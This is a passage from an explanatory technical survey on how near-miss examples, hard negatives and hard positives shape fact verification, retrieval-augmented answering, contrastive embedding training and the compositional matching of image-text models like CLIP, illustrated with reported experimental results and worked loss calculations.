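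| Training data | Verdict changed | Adversarial claims | Edited pairs | Ordinary FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 64.6 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 96.5 |
| FEVER and MNLI | 70.4 | 70.0 | 89.8 | 96.8 |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 90.9 | 80.9 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
| VitaminC | 89.6 | 82.5 | 94.8 | 76.0 |

Adding VitaminC to the training data barely lowered accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims. The adversarial claims are the most convincing test, because the hand-edited pairs were made with the same editing procedure as part of VitaminC. More data alone does not explain the gain. Adding MNLI lowered accuracy on the adversarial claims, and when Schuster and colleagues held the training set at 100,000 examples, accuracy on both difficult tests rose with the share taken from VitaminC.

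The experiment leaves out hard positives, which are passages reworded without changing the facts. The annotators rejected about 200,000 revisions because no fact had changed, as when an editor replaced "stringent" with "drastic" in a sentence about travel bans. The researchers used this kind of revision to train a separate model that flags factual edits, but not to train or test the verifiers, so they did not measure whether the verifiers were oversensitive to rewording. The real revisions are also rather uniform. Almost half of a sample of their claims concerned quantities, which people update often, and training on narrow edits can leave a model insensitive to other kinds of evidence. The hand-edited part of the data, which is mostly about people and other entities, partly offsets this.

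### When the passage does not settle the claim

Some revisions only add a fact. The version without that fact gets the third label, "not enough information", and is naturally paired with the version that includes it, which settles the claim. Most datasets have no such natural pair for this label. Almost any passage fails to settle a given claim, so the dataset's builders have to choose one.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested how much the choice matters. They built several versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims written by experts, with comparable supporting and refuting examples but different passages under the third label, "not enough information". One version used a fixed marker that there was no evidence, and another used passages about unrelated claims. A third used passages that shared many words with the claim, found with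 BM25, a standard word-matching search formula. A fourth used passages that did not settle the claim, taken from papers cited for it. They trained DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, on each version and tested it on all of them. The scores are F1 for the "not enough information" label, where 1 is perfect.

| Training passages | Marker test | Unrelated test | High-overlap test | Cited-paper test |
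|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| High-overlap | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited paper | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The first verifier had learned only to recognise the marker. It never gave the third label to a high-overlap or cited-paper passage, and two other networks did the same in all five training runs. Models trained on unrelated passages learned to compare topics, which is more useful but still fails when the topic matches and the decisive fact is missing. Training on the difficult passages carried over to the easy ones much better than the reverse.

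Difficult passages are more likely to be mislabelled. Two annotators checked 250 of them and found that 10.8% actually supported or refuted the claim. The verifier trained on high-overlap text correctly classified 69% of 54 verified test passages as insufficient, compared with 22% after training on unrelated passages and none after training on the marker. Most errors were "supports" verdicts, as one would expect if the model treated shared vocabulary as agreement.

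Training on difficult passages taught the verifier to label information as missing, but it also made the verifier poor at telling support from refutation. F1 scores for a single label don't show this problem. On tests with cited-paper passages, the verifier trained on such passages had an average F1 of only 0.386 across all three labels. The verifier trained on unrelated passages scored 0.415 on the same tests, despite being much worse at the missing-information label.

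Training on a mixture of all the constructions raised recognition of the 54 verified passages to 91.5%. But those passages came from the high-overlap and cited-paper constructions, both of which were in the mixture, so the result doesn't show that the verifier can handle constructions absent from its training data. Human checking can still leave superficial differences between passages. Qiu and colleagues verified another set of insufficient passages, taken from the same documents as the real evidence, and simple features such as length were nearly enough to distinguish them from the other verified passages. The same-document passages averaged 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the others averaged 217.

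A larger model can acquire the same shortcut and lose an ability it already had. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, recognised 96.3% of the verified passages before fine-tuning, partly because it used the third label too often. Fine-tuning on the marker version reduced this to 1.1%. After fine-tuning on the full mixture, the model recognised 85.6%, but it used the third label about as often as it should and was much better at spotting refuted claims.

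### Deleting the decisive words

Deleting part of a sufficient passage is a more controlled way to create an insufficient one. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed whole sentences or optional phrases, keeping the rest grammatical. For example, a passage that dates the discovery of uranium-235 to 1935 refutes a claim that someone discovered it in 2005, but not after "in 1935" is deleted. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on FEVER, on VitaminC and on HoVer, whose claims require facts from several articles. They kept only test examples that all three models had judged correctly before the deletion, and asked people whether the shortened passage was still sufficient.

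In 1,000 cases where all three models still considered the evidence sufficient after a deletion, people disagreed in 430. When the models agreed that something was missing, they were right in 972 of 1,000 cases. They detected 63% of the gaps left by deleted dates but only 21% of those left by deleted adverbial modifiers, such as "heavily" in a sentence about who revised a screenplay. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that training on VitaminC directs models to the parts of a passage that matter. RoBERTa's results fit this, since it scored 69.1 on the VitaminC deletions and 59.1 on FEVER's, but BERT scored slightly lower on VitaminC's.

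The researchers then used deletion to make training data. They labeled a shortened passage "not enough information" if two other models agreed that it was insufficient. They also added a hard positive, which was the full original passage followed by a distracting sentence that shared words with the claim. The hard positive kept the original verdict, while the distracting sentence on its own counted as insufficient. A model trained on all of these can't succeed by treating every altered passage as insufficient, or by treating shared words as support. It could still make some use of length, because deletion shortens a passage and adding a distracting sentence lengthens it.

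BERT's F1 score on HoVer rose from 58.2 to 75.0 on the deletion test and from 80.8 to 81.9 on ordinary test claims. The other models also improved on both tests. The same procedure produced the training and test deletions, so part of the larger gain on the deletion test may come from familiarity with that procedure.

Fact-checking systems still struggle to recognise insufficient evidence in realistic settings. The second AVeriTeC competition used real-world claims and evidence from the web, and no system scored above 0.1 on the labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026).

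### Passages that distract

A fact checker's verdict concerns only the relation between the claim and the passage. A model that writes answers to questions has a source besides the passage, because it may have learned the answer in pretraining. Many systems retrieve passages and pass them to such a model, and some of these passages will be about the right subject but not contain the answer.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how misleading such a passage is. They instruct a model to answer a question q from a passage p, and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. For a passage that lacks the answer, the distracting effect is

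DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The measure cannot show whether the model took its answer from the passage or from memory, so the researchers use it mainly to rank passages for the same question. The rankings from seven models correlated fairly well, with coefficients between 0.47 and 0.76.

One study collected distracting passages through ordinary retrieval and had a language model write others. Some of the written passages described a hypothetical case, and others mentioned a wrong answer while denying it or calling it uncertain. According to one, people wrongly believe that Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The small model Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer even though another passage in its prompt named the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*. Retrieved passages were the most distracting on average, and more so when a second model had reranked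 them to put the best matches first. Improving a search system can therefore make the irrelevant passages it still returns more misleading.

Adding a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 alongside a passage that contained the answer lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points across the seven models. Adding one with an effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points, and often by only 1 or 2.

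The researchers then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. In one version, the passages were the top search results. In the other, they were the most distracting ones available, and half of the examples also included a passage with the answer. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B after training on each version, with the top search results first.

| Test questions | No passage has the answer | A passage has the answer |
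|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.0 → 32.0 | 62.4 → 59.8 |
| PopQA | 16.6 → 21.6 | 73.2 → 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | 56.8 → 68.9 | 87.1 → 87.0 |
| WebQuestions | 28.4 → 36.8 | 59.9 → 59.7 |

The gains are in the first column, where the right answer could come only from the model's memory. Training with hard distractors had taught the model to disregard misleading passages and answer from memory. This is useful, but it isn't reliance on evidence. When the evidence was present (second column), accuracy fell slightly, although the smaller Llama-3.2-3B improved on three of the four datasets, by 1 to 3.6 points. The training sets may also have differed in more than difficulty. By design, half of the hard examples had no passage with the answer, so training on them rewarded answering from memory.

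Distractors also don't have to be synthetic or hedged to lower accuracy. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding true passages that answer a slightly different question lowered search agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 points over 12 pairings of model and benchmark.

### How fine-tuning raises and then lowers the use of context

The opposite failure is ignoring a passage that does contain the answer. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, studied this failure during instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns to follow instructions. Their test passages contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining, and included biographies of real people with altered facts, accounts of invented world events, and requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word. A model that uses its context should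 give the altered answer.

When the researchers tuned Llama2-7B on TULU, a general instruction dataset, the share of such answers rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks improved throughout. Other models and datasets showed the same rise and fall.

Removing training examples about countries and capitals did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so memorising those facts was not the cause. Keeping only examples that came with a context did not prevent it either. It did help to remove the quarter of these examples whose answers the model could already predict best without the context. For example, if the question of which country Lionel Messi plays for comes with a passage about his career, the model can answer from memory, and training on the example does not discourage this.

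The explanation comes from a small transformer with one layer. Its input consists of a context c, a subject s and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". Leaving out a term for the relation itself, the score of a possible answer a is

score(a) = α_c · v_c(a) + α_s · v_s(a)

Here α_c and α_s are the model's attention to the context and the subject, and v_c(a) and v_s(a) measure how strongly each points to a. In some training examples, only the context points to the right answer. These have a high loss at first, so they dominate the early updates and move attention towards the context. Once the model answers them well, they contribute little, and examples whose answers the model has already memorized drive the later updates. In these, the subject points to the answer more strongly than the context does, so they move attention back towards the subject. The proof covers only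 two training steps at a suitably chosen learning rate, so it illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't predict how far attention will shift in a large model.

By this account, counterfactual passages should stop the decline, because the remembered answer is wrong for them. Goyal, Baek and colleagues added passages in which a program had replaced one name with another, amounting to 10% of Alpaca, a second instruction dataset. Models then followed the altered biographies clearly more often, but did no better on the sayings. Their accuracy on SQuAD, a standard reading test with true passages, fell from 76% to 62%. The researchers attribute this drop to training on the swapped passages, which penalises answers that agree with known facts. If so, the models had partly learned a new shortcut, which was to avoid the answer they remembered. Pairing each swapped passage with its original would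 penalise this shortcut. When the swapped passages made up only 1% of TULU, SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly, but the decline in context use continued.

Those models date from 2023, and newer models ignore the context less often in some tests. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradicting passage at least 94% of the time. The same paper cites earlier evidence of oversensitivity, in which an irrelevant passage made six models abandon a correct answer in over 60% of cases.

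It is also debatable whether a model should follow a false passage. This question doesn't arise in VitaminC because its labels concern what a passage supports. But a user who asks for the capital of France presumably wants the real one. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models in three families reject brief false statements more often than the models they were tuned from, and interprets this as well-judged scepticism. *Task Matters* (2025) also warns that stronger reliance on context does harm when the model should use its own knowledge.

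Fine-tuning on more context does not resolve this conflict. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), such fine-tuning made Qwen3 models of several sizes more accurate when the test passages supported the right answer, but generally less accurate when the passages were missing or contradicted it. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for improving the use of context, includes a training mixture in which the model must follow counterfactual passages, but must keep its answer when a question it already answers correctly is paired with an irrelevant or empty passage.

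## How hard negatives shape a contrastive loss

The models in the last two sections give an answer or a verdict. Many other systems only match items. A search engine matches a query to a passage, and CLIP, a widely used image-text model, matches a picture to its caption. Such systems usually learn by *contrastive learning*, which raises the similarity scores of matched items and lowers those of mismatched ones. In this training, a near-miss serves as a mismatched item, and often as a hard negative.

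An encoder, a neural network, turns each item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. The similarity of two items is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each training step compares an *anchor*, such as a picture, with one positive, such as its caption, and with many negatives, usually the captions of the other pictures in the batch. Methods for unlabelled pictures make their own positives. SimCLR, a standard method of this kind, makes two versions of each picture by randomly cropping and recolouring it. It uses one version as the anchor, the other as the positive, and versions of other pictures as negatives.

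Sampling a few negatives began largely as a way to save computation. The program word2vec compared each true neighbour of a word with a handful of other words, because comparing it with the whole vocabulary took too much computation (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Does Negative Sampling Matter?*). However, the choice of negatives matters a great deal because of how the loss works.

### Where the push goes

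The usual loss is InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. If s₊ is the anchor's similarity to the positive, s_k its similarity to negative k, and τ a setting called the temperature, then

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of the whole line-up. Write P_k for the probability of picking negative k instead. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive the gradient:

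∂L/∂s_k = P_k/τ and ∂L/∂s₊ = −(1/τ) Σ_k P_k

Training pushes each negative away in proportion to the probability the model assigns to it being the positive, and pulls the positive closer with a force equal to the sum of these pushes.

Take a temperature of 0.1, a positive at similarity 0.9, one near-miss at 0.8 and 100 random negatives at 0.1. The exponentials are e⁹ ≈ 8,103 for the positive, e⁸ ≈ 2,981 for the near-miss, and 100 × e ≈ 272 for the random negatives together. The near-miss carries about eleven times the combined weight of the hundred, and nearly 1,100 times the weight of any one of them. The temperature controls this concentration:

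| Temperature | Near-miss's weight ÷ weight of all 100 random negatives | Near-miss's share of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 220 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 91.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 24.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 3.9% |

Batch size also affects how much of the push a near-miss gets. With about 32,000 random negatives, roughly as many as CLIP used, the same near-miss would get only 3% of the push at a temperature of 0.1.

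Wang and Liu tested both extremes of temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and a model trained on that limiting loss learned nothing useful. As it approaches infinity, all negatives count equally, and the models were clearly worse than with the ordinary loss. These models became competitive when trained only on the nearest negatives, so concentrating on hard negatives seems to matter more than how it is done. A drawback of a low temperature is that the loss pushes an anchor away from its nearest neighbours, which often show the same kind of thing.

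### Tilting the choice towards hard negatives

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, make the difficulty adjustable. They start from two principles: a negative should really belong to a different class from the anchor, and the most useful negatives are those whose embeddings currently lie close to the anchor's. Let p be the distribution of items in the data, and let f(x)·f(x⁻) be the similarity already divided by the temperature. Their method samples negatives from

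q_β(x⁻) ∝ exp(β f(x)·f(x⁻)) p(x⁻)

With β = 0, this is random sampling. With β = 1, 101 draws in the example above would contain about 93 copies of the near-miss on average, compared with one in the plain batch. The method reweights the negatives already in the batch instead of drawing new ones. This reweighting takes two extra lines of code.

The tilt serves the second principle and endangers the first, because nobody has labelled the classes and the items closest to the anchor are the likeliest to share its class. To correct for this, the method uses the class prior π, the probability that a random item belongs to the anchor's class. The tilted distribution is a mixture of same-class items (q_β⁺) and different-class items (q_β⁻), so a rearrangement isolates the second group:

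q_β = π q_β⁺ + (1 − π) q_β⁻, hence q_β⁻ = (q_β − π q_β⁺)/(1 − π)

The researchers estimate q_β from the batch and q_β⁺ from an altered copy of the anchor, and either estimate π from labelled data or tune it. In effect, they subtract the average weight that same-class items would contribute. This doesn't identify which items are in the same class, so if the near-miss at 0.8 belonged to the anchor's class, it would still receive nearly all of the push.

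As β grows without limit, only the nearest item of another class counts. Robinson and colleagues prove that the best embedding for this worst case maps each class to a single point, with each point as far as possible from its nearest neighbour. For four equally common classes on an ordinary sphere, the points would form a regular tetrahedron. With an embedding close to this optimum, items can also be classified accurately by their nearest class point.

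With 510 negatives per anchor, hard sampling improved the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the embeddings by 7.3 points over SimCLR on the image collection STL10 and by 3 points on CIFAR100. The gains over the class-prior correction alone were 3.2 and 1.9 points. On CIFAR10 a slight gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew, and results for sentences were mixed. Raising β further did not reliably help on images and could do harm. When the researchers used class labels to supply true positives, however, accuracy rose with β until it levelled off. They conclude that the harm comes from same-class items that the approximate correction misses.

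### What separates the classes

The guarantee covers how far apart the classes lie, but not which feature separates them. If every scan with fluid came from one hospital and every scan without it from another, an encoder that used only the hospital's mark could reach the same optimal loss as one that used the fluid.

The choice of negatives does influence which features the encoder uses. Van den Oord and colleagues show that with random negatives the optimal value of exp(s/τ), for an item x and an anchor c, is proportional to p(x | c)/p(x). This ratio measures how much more likely x is as a match for c than as a random item. If the negatives come from some other distribution q, the same derivation gives p(x | c)/q(x). Suppose that items have two independent features, a topic and a detail, and that every negative shares the anchor's topic. The topic then has the same distribution among positives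 and negatives, so it cancels:

p(topic | c) p(detail | c) / [p(topic | c) p(detail)] = p(detail | c)/p(detail)

Only the detail still affects the score. Labelled pairs produce a similar cancellation, in which whatever the editor leaves unchanged loses its weight.

In the InfoNCE paper, van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on speech from 251 people to pick out the true continuation of a recording, then measured how accurately the basic sounds of speech could be identified from its embeddings. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by various speakers. It rose to 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker, so that the encoder could not use the voice to pick out the true continuation.

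In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) examine a drawback of this cancellation. They say an encoder *suppresses* a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. For idealised data with independent and evenly spread features, they prove that, for any given feature, some encoders with the lowest possible InfoNCE loss suppress it and others preserve it. The loss requires only that matches lie together and everything else spreads out evenly, and an encoder can achieve both by using colour and ignoring shape. They also prove that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share the values of some features, every encoder with the lowest loss suppresses those features. Near-misses can therefore force an encoder to use the decisive detail, but training on them alone does not reward it for preserving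 the topic they share.

To test this, the researchers used artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. They trained 33 encoders with different settings. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Making the task harder, by lowering the temperature or raising β, reduced errors on shape and texture but increased them on colour. Harder negatives changed which features the encoders represented, but did not get them to represent all three.

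Their remedy, *implicit feature modification*, lowers the positive's similarity by a small amount ε, raises every negative's by the same amount, and averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. With ε = 0.1, the positive in the worked example falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the near-miss rises from 0.8 to 0.9, which raises the loss from 0.34 to 1.38. The features that currently separate the two are no longer enough, so the encoder has to find others, while the ordinary loss preserves the old ones. On the artificial images, this improved how well the encoder represented colour, shape and texture at every temperature tested. The gains on real data were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. For lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but most classification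 results barely changed.

### Why the easy feature usually wins

*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) describes a simple case of suppression. Every CIFAR-10 image had a small, unique watermark added to its corner before SimCLR training. The encoder could match two versions of an image by the watermark alone, and the loss quickly dropped to zero. By the gradient formula, every P_k is then close to zero too, so almost no gradient remains to teach the encoder what the image shows.

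When an easy feature and a useful one would both lower the loss, the training procedure determines which one the model learns. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analyse a linear encoder trained with a loss related to InfoNCE, on data with one class feature and several irrelevant ones. When the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, some encoders that minimise the loss still preserve the class feature. But the one with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most across the data, which may not include the class feature. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, usually favours simple solutions like this one, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. The proof covers only the smallest-weight solution, but simulations with gradient descent matched it.

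Larger embeddings can help a model keep the class feature. Xue and colleagues added a random bit to each CIFAR-100 picture, as an extra channel that SimCLR-style training could use for matching. Classifying the 100 kinds of object from the embeddings was then 11.7% accurate with a narrow network and 38.5% accurate with a much wider one. The wider network also had more capacity in general, so embedding size may not explain the whole difference. But if the random alterations disturb the class feature and leave a distinctive background intact, the smallest-weight solution drops the class feature however large the embedding is.

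Training with class labels can also erase differences within a class. When Xue and colleagues trained on 20 broad CIFAR-100 categories, treating all members of a category as matches, the embeddings first became better at distinguishing the 100 narrower classes and later lost much of that ability. An encoder trained to group all scans with fluid might likewise discard how much fluid there is, and a near-miss question could depend on that amount. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, combining the labelled and unlabelled losses raised accuracy on the narrower classes from 26.1% to 41.4%.

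Whether feature suppression matters therefore depends on what the representation is for. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a paper on diagnosing a form of leukaemia, defines suppression as occurring when the representation misses one or more of a chosen family of target features.

### Naming a feature is not enough

In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) tested whether adding data that mention a missing feature can restore it, using a model that matches sounds to text. Adding a large amount of ordinary speech to the training data made the model much better at recognising spoken keywords but worse at recognising emotion. Tonmoy then tried two further rounds of training, one on recordings of actors speaking twelve fixed sentences in six emotions, and the other on clips whose captions mention a vocal emotion or a sound such as laughter. The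 model had equal exposure to each collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clips added | Keywords | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speech data | – | 13.3 | 34.8 |
| After the speech data | – | 89.4 | 21.1 |
| Then fixed sentences | 7,442 | 84.5 | 50.8 |
| Then captions naming emotion | 29,428 | 92.9 | 21.0 |

A caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" names the emotion, but a model can distinguish it from the negatives by the ducks alone. When the spoken sentences are fixed, clips often differ only in the speaker and the emotion. The captions do not identify the speaker, so in those cases the model has to use the emotion.

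The two collections also differ in content, since one contains acted speech and the other mostly everyday sounds. Tonmoy therefore kept the second collection's audio and reduced the variety of its captions until emotion was what distinguished them. Emotion accuracy rose by 8.9 points, averaged over three runs, and keyword accuracy fell. Grouping similar scenes in the same batch had no such effect, perhaps because similar scenes still differ in many details besides the voice. The caption experiment is good evidence that how captions differ from each other matters more than whether they mention emotion. However, it also removed everything else the captions could have taught, so it resembles training an emotion classifier more than adding a few near-misses to an ordinary dataset.

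### Negatives that give themselves away

Near-misses written to order should supply the missing contrasts, but the text can carry traces of how it was written. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write hard negatives for search queries, then trained a retriever on them. The scores below rate the top ten results, with a maximum score of 100.

| Negatives | mMARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
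|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Written by the model | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |

When a retriever was trained on both generated and found negatives, a generated negative had slightly more weight in the loss than a found one early in training, but only about a two-hundredth as much by the end. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the retriever learning to recognise the style of generated text, which lets it reject these passages without judging their relevance. Bad negatives may also explain some of the drop, since about 24% of the generated passages formed clusters of their own, and these were more often vague or off topic.

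The paper also reports that gradients from the written negatives interfered with learning, and that they stayed as large as those from the found negatives even as the written negatives' weight fell to almost zero. Gradients that large are hard to reconcile with the formula above, in which the push on a negative is proportional to its weight. Either the measurement leaves the weight out, or the similarity scores of written passages had become hundreds of times more sensitive to the model's parameters. The drop in search quality on three datasets would stand even if gradient interference did not cause it.

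The proposed method lists what a passage must contain to answer the query, then has the language model write passages that each fail one of those requirements. During training, an extra term spreads out the similarity scores of the written passages so that they overlap with those of the found ones. Training this way beat training with found negatives alone by 1 to 3 points on all four datasets.

A negative is also easy to spot if it is never the right answer. *BindCLIP* (2026), a method for matching drug molecules to pockets in proteins, gives every pocket negatives that closely resemble the correct molecule. Every update pushes these negatives away, so their embeddings collapse into a distant region, and the model can reject them without using any information about the pocket. BindCLIP adds a term that keeps each negative fairly close to the molecule it resembles to counter this. VitaminC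 avoids the shortcut because each of its sentences supports one claim and refutes another.

### Negatives made by arithmetic

Because the loss uses only embeddings, a negative doesn't have to correspond to a real picture or sentence. MoCHi, a method Xu, Lian and colleagues (2022) review in *Negative Sampling for Contrastive Representation Learning*, makes new negatives by mixing the embeddings of existing hard negatives and the positive. Mixing tends to produce harder negatives because embeddings lie on a sphere. If two captions each have similarity 0.8 to a picture and 0.6 to each other, their average, rescaled to length 1, has similarity 0.89 to the picture.

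Such recipes work well when models train on pictures alone. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) tried six of them in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, while training CLIP from scratch on about 1.7 million captioned pictures. Each anchor got 64 synthetic negatives, built from the 256 most similar wrong matches in its batch. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet without further training.

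| Synthetic negatives | Temperature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | learned | 10.4 |
| All six recipes, some using the anchor's embedding | learned | 7.6 |
| All six, using the correct match's embedding instead | learned | 8.7 |
| Two recipes that use only wrong matches | learned | 10.0 |
| None | fixed | 10.1 |
| Two recipes that use only wrong matches | fixed | 11.0 |

Applying these recipes for making hard negatives directly to CLIP failed because CLIP places pictures and captions in separate regions of the embedding space. One recipe moves a wrong caption's embedding further from the picture's, which takes it out of the captions' region. About 88% of these negatives were easier than almost all real hard negatives, so the model learned little from them. Another recipe blends the wrong caption's embedding with the picture's. The result is hard to reject only because it contains part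 of the picture, and it also resembles the correct caption.

Using the correct caption instead of the picture in the blend keeps the blend among the captions but makes it partly correct. The blend's average similarity to the correct caption was 0.48, compared with 0.19 for a random caption. The loss then pulls the correct caption towards the picture while pushing away a partial copy of that caption. The two recipes that worked avoid this by mixing two wrong captions or adding a little random noise to one wrong caption.

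Training with synthetic negatives still required a fixed temperature. CLIP normally learns its temperature, but with these negatives it fell to the lowest allowed value, 0.01, within half an epoch. This may be because lowering the temperature can remove nearly all of the loss without moving any embedding. In the worked example, at a temperature of 0.01, the near-miss with similarity 0.8 has only a 0.005% chance of being picked over the positive with similarity 0.9.

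Giakoumoglou and colleagues also tested whether giving real hard negatives more weight would work as well as adding synthetic ones. Repeating the real hard negatives gave 10.4% and reweighting them gave 10.5%, so the synthetic ones helped slightly more. With about 7.2 million captioned pictures, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 35.3%, in a single training run.

These benchmarks measure general matching. Harder negatives of any kind may push an encoder to find new features, but mixing embeddings cannot determine which ones, and this limit matters more for near-misses. If the encoder gives "fluid" and "no fluid" the same embedding, no mixture of its embeddings contains the difference, so somebody has to find or write a caption that does.

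## Image-text models that learn to detect altered captions

CLIP scores how well a caption matches a picture, but it makes little use of word order. Given a picture of a grazing horse, it may score "the grass is eating the horse" above "the horse is eating the grass". *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) measured this with ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 test cases. CLIP picked the right caption in 63% of the tests on relations, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 62% on attributes, where the wrong caption swapped two adjectives, turning a crouched cat beside an open door into an open cat beside a crouched door.

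Ordinary training does little to teach CLIP word order. A batch of random captions rarely contains two with the same words in a different order, so CLIP can usually find the match from which words occur. When the researchers shuffled the words of the captions in a standard search test, most models found the right pictures almost as often as before.

Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds the missing contrasts to training. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives or phrases in each caption, so that "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". The altered captions join the batch as hard negatives, as do real pictures similar to those already in the batch, with their captions. After fine-tuning on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, accuracy rose to 81% on relations and 71% on attributes. On a test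 of picking the original COCO caption over four scrambled versions, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. Performance on image classification and search barely fell. Deciding which animal is eating and which is drinking seems to require the picture, so the gains looked like better understanding.

No picture in the training data matches an altered caption, so altered captions are always wrong answers. The BindCLIP paper reports that a model can learn to reject negatives like these without using the other half of the pair. NegCLIP's training allows the same shortcut, so the model could learn to reject altered captions without using the picture.

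### Captions that read oddly

The tests had a similar flaw, because some altered captions could be detected without seeing the picture. "The grass is eating the horse," for example, is an unlikely caption for any picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from several benchmarks, without the pictures, to two text-only models. One rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other checks its grammar. On nine of ten tasks, the better of these models beat all 17 versions of CLIP in the comparison.

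Their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses wrong captions that ChatGPT wrote to be fluent and sensible. People removed any that fit the picture. The researchers then kept a subset in which the right and wrong captions were equally likely to score higher on plausibility and grammar, which lowered both text-only models to chance accuracy.

They also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with different kinds of hard negatives, and once without any. The table shows percentage accuracy on captions altered using the older rules and on SugarCrepe.

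| Fine-tuning | Old rules, word replaced | Old rules, negated | SugarCrepe, word replaced | SugarCrepe, words swapped | SugarCrepe, detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| Ordinary captions | 77.1 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| With replaced words | 94.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| With swapped words | 82.9 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| With negations | 77.2 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 | 85.8 |

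Training with replaced-word negatives raised accuracy on replaced words 17 points above ordinary fine-tuning when the test captions were made with the old rules, but only 3.5 points on SugarCrepe. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO captions accounted for more than half of each model's total gain on SugarCrepe. The model trained on negated captions is the clearest case of a shortcut. It was almost perfect on negated captions but no better than the ordinarily fine-tuned model on anything else in the table, as one would expect if it had learned to reject any caption containing "no" or "not". Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe for this reason.

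Even SugarCrepe's smaller gains may overstate what the models learned. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on captions, ending with those from COCO, and had it choose the likelier caption in each pair. Without seeing the images, it averaged 82.3% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for CLIP, which did see them. SugarCrepe had been filtered with text-only models, which removed only the cues those models could detect. The grammar checker used in the filtering scored 52.7%, but another model from the same family scored 68.5% and a larger language model scored 79.5%. NegCLIP could have learned the same patterns of phrasing when it was fine-tuned on COCO, but the experiment did not test this.

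### A harmless rewording

A second correct caption, altered as lightly as the wrong one, makes this shortcut visible. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added such a hard positive to the original caption and hard negative for each of 56,191 pictures, which gives 112,382 altered captions in all. There are two kinds of edit:

| | Original | Hard negative | Hard positive |
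|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | cutting board next to pan | cutting board far from pan | cutting board near pan |
| Swap | the crouched cat and the open door | the open cat and the crouched door | the open door and the crouched cat |

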